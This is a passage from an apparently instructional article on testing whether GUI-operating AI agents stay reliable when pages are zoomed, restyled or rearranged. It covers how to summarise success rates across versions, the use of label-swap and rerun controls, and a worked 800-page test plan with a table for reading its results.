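Enlarging the page moves some elements off the screen and adds no new ones, so a test can also check that the buttons a model lists are a subset of those it listed before. For whole tasks, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state of the system, so two descriptions of the same meeting should lead to the same calendar entry, whatever steps the agent takes.

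An agent that is consistently wrong still passes this method's tests. For example, a model that always clicks the website's logo satisfies the scaling relation perfectly. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026), which tests reasoning agents, uses seven changes that preserve a problem's meaning and one control that alters it. Similarly, a GUI tester could swap only the labels on "Submit" and "Cancel" as a control. The click should then move to the other button. If it doesn't, the model isn't reading the labels.

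### Mean, worst case or every version

Suppose an agent's hit rates on five versions of the same pages are 90, 88, 87, 85 and 60%. The mean, 82%, is a sensible prediction of its hit rate in use only if the agent will meet the five versions equally often. Otherwise, the average should weight each rate by how often the agent will meet that version.

The worst case, 60%, matters to a user who always works with that version. Someone who needs large text is not helped by an agent's good average at normal size. But the lowest of several measured rates tends to be too low by chance. If six themes all have a true success rate of 85% and the agent has 20 independent runs with each, the lowest measured rate will average about 75%. With 800 runs each, it will average about 83%. To avoid this bias, a tester can identify the worst theme on half of the pages and measure its success rate on the other half.

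DigiWorld's analysis also gives the 90th percentile of the differences between matched conditions, which only a tenth of them exceed. This percentile depends less on a single extreme value than the worst case does, but chance inflates it too.

The share of pages on which the agent succeeds in every version depends on whether it fails on the same pages each time. In the example, it can't be higher than 60%. It also can't be lower than

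100 − (10 + 12 + 13 + 15 + 40) = 10%

which would happen if no page caused more than one miss. The same five hit rates are therefore compatible with anything from 10 to 60%. A value near 60% means that the misses are concentrated on a few difficult pages. A value near 10% means that almost every page has some version that defeats the agent. Adding versions can only lower this score, so it is comparable only between agents that faced the same set.

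### A worked test plan

Suppose a developer notices that an agent misses more buttons on zoomed-out pages. The developer wants to know why, and whether new themes or rearranged pages would also cause problems.

The developer saves 800 web pages, at most four from any website, and writes one direct instruction for each page. Every target has a 16-pixel label and lies within the top-left 1536 by 864 pixels of a full-HD screen, so it stays in view at 125% zoom.

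**Zoom and text size.** Four zoom levels, crossed with four font sizes, give these label heights in pixels:

| | Text 125% | Text 100% | Text 75% | Text 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zoom 125%** | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| **Zoom 100%** | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| **Zoom 75%** | 15 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| **Zoom 50%** | 10 | 8 | 6 | (4) |

The developer scales the rendered page so that nothing reflows, and keeps each button's box the same size when only the text changes. Several text heights appear in more than one cell, which allows comparisons at equal text size. The developer omits the 4-pixel cell because its capitals would be less than 3 pixels high, too small for any model in the eye exam to read. A trial with people may rule out the 6-pixel cells as well.

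Six theme stylesheets change colours and borders but not the order or size of elements. All keep the contrast at 4.5:1 or higher, so poor legibility can't explain a drop in performance.

**Order.** Three rearrangements keep the original style and move the target by at least 300 pixels.

The agent gets every original screenshot twice, as a rerun control. As a second control, the developer swaps the target's label with that of a neighbouring button on another 100 pages.

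The 15 cells, the rerun, the six themes and the three rearrangements make 25 sets of 800 screenshots, or 20,000 clicks. The label swap adds another 100. By the earlier formula, a test with 800 pairs can reliably detect a change of 3 to 4 points if 10 to 15% of clicks flip. Before the test, the developer names a few main comparisons, such as 75% zoom against 75% text, and treats the rest as exploratory.

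| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| 75% zoom and 75% text do equal harm | The letters are too small |
| 75% zoom does harm, 75% text doesn't | The cause is the smaller button, its new position or the extra content |
| 75% zoom does harm, 125% zoom helps | Small targets or small letters are the problem |
| 75% and 125% zoom both do harm | The model depends on the usual scale or positions |
| Many more flips than in the rerun, but no net loss | The change makes clicks less stable, not less accurate overall |
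| One theme does harm, the others don't | Something specific to that theme, such as the look of one type of button |
| Rearranging does harm, themes don't | The model expects elements in their usual places |
| The click stays put after a label swap | The model isn't using the label |

When a test crosses zoom with text size, the two changes may seem to make each other worse simply because the text has become too small to read. Suppose the agent hits 90% of the original targets, 84% at 75% zoom, 89% with 75% text and 76% with both. The separate losses are 6 points and 1 point, but the combined loss is 14, twice their sum. The label is 9 pixels high with both changes and 12 with either one alone, so its smaller size could explain the extra loss.

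The cell with 50% text at normal zoom can help show whether small text alone causes the combined loss, because its labels are only 8 pixels high but its buttons are full size. If the agent still scores 88% there, it can read small letters, and the loss comes from combining them with smaller or displaced buttons. If it scores only 77%, small text explains most of the combined loss, and the developer should first try sending the agent sharper screenshots.
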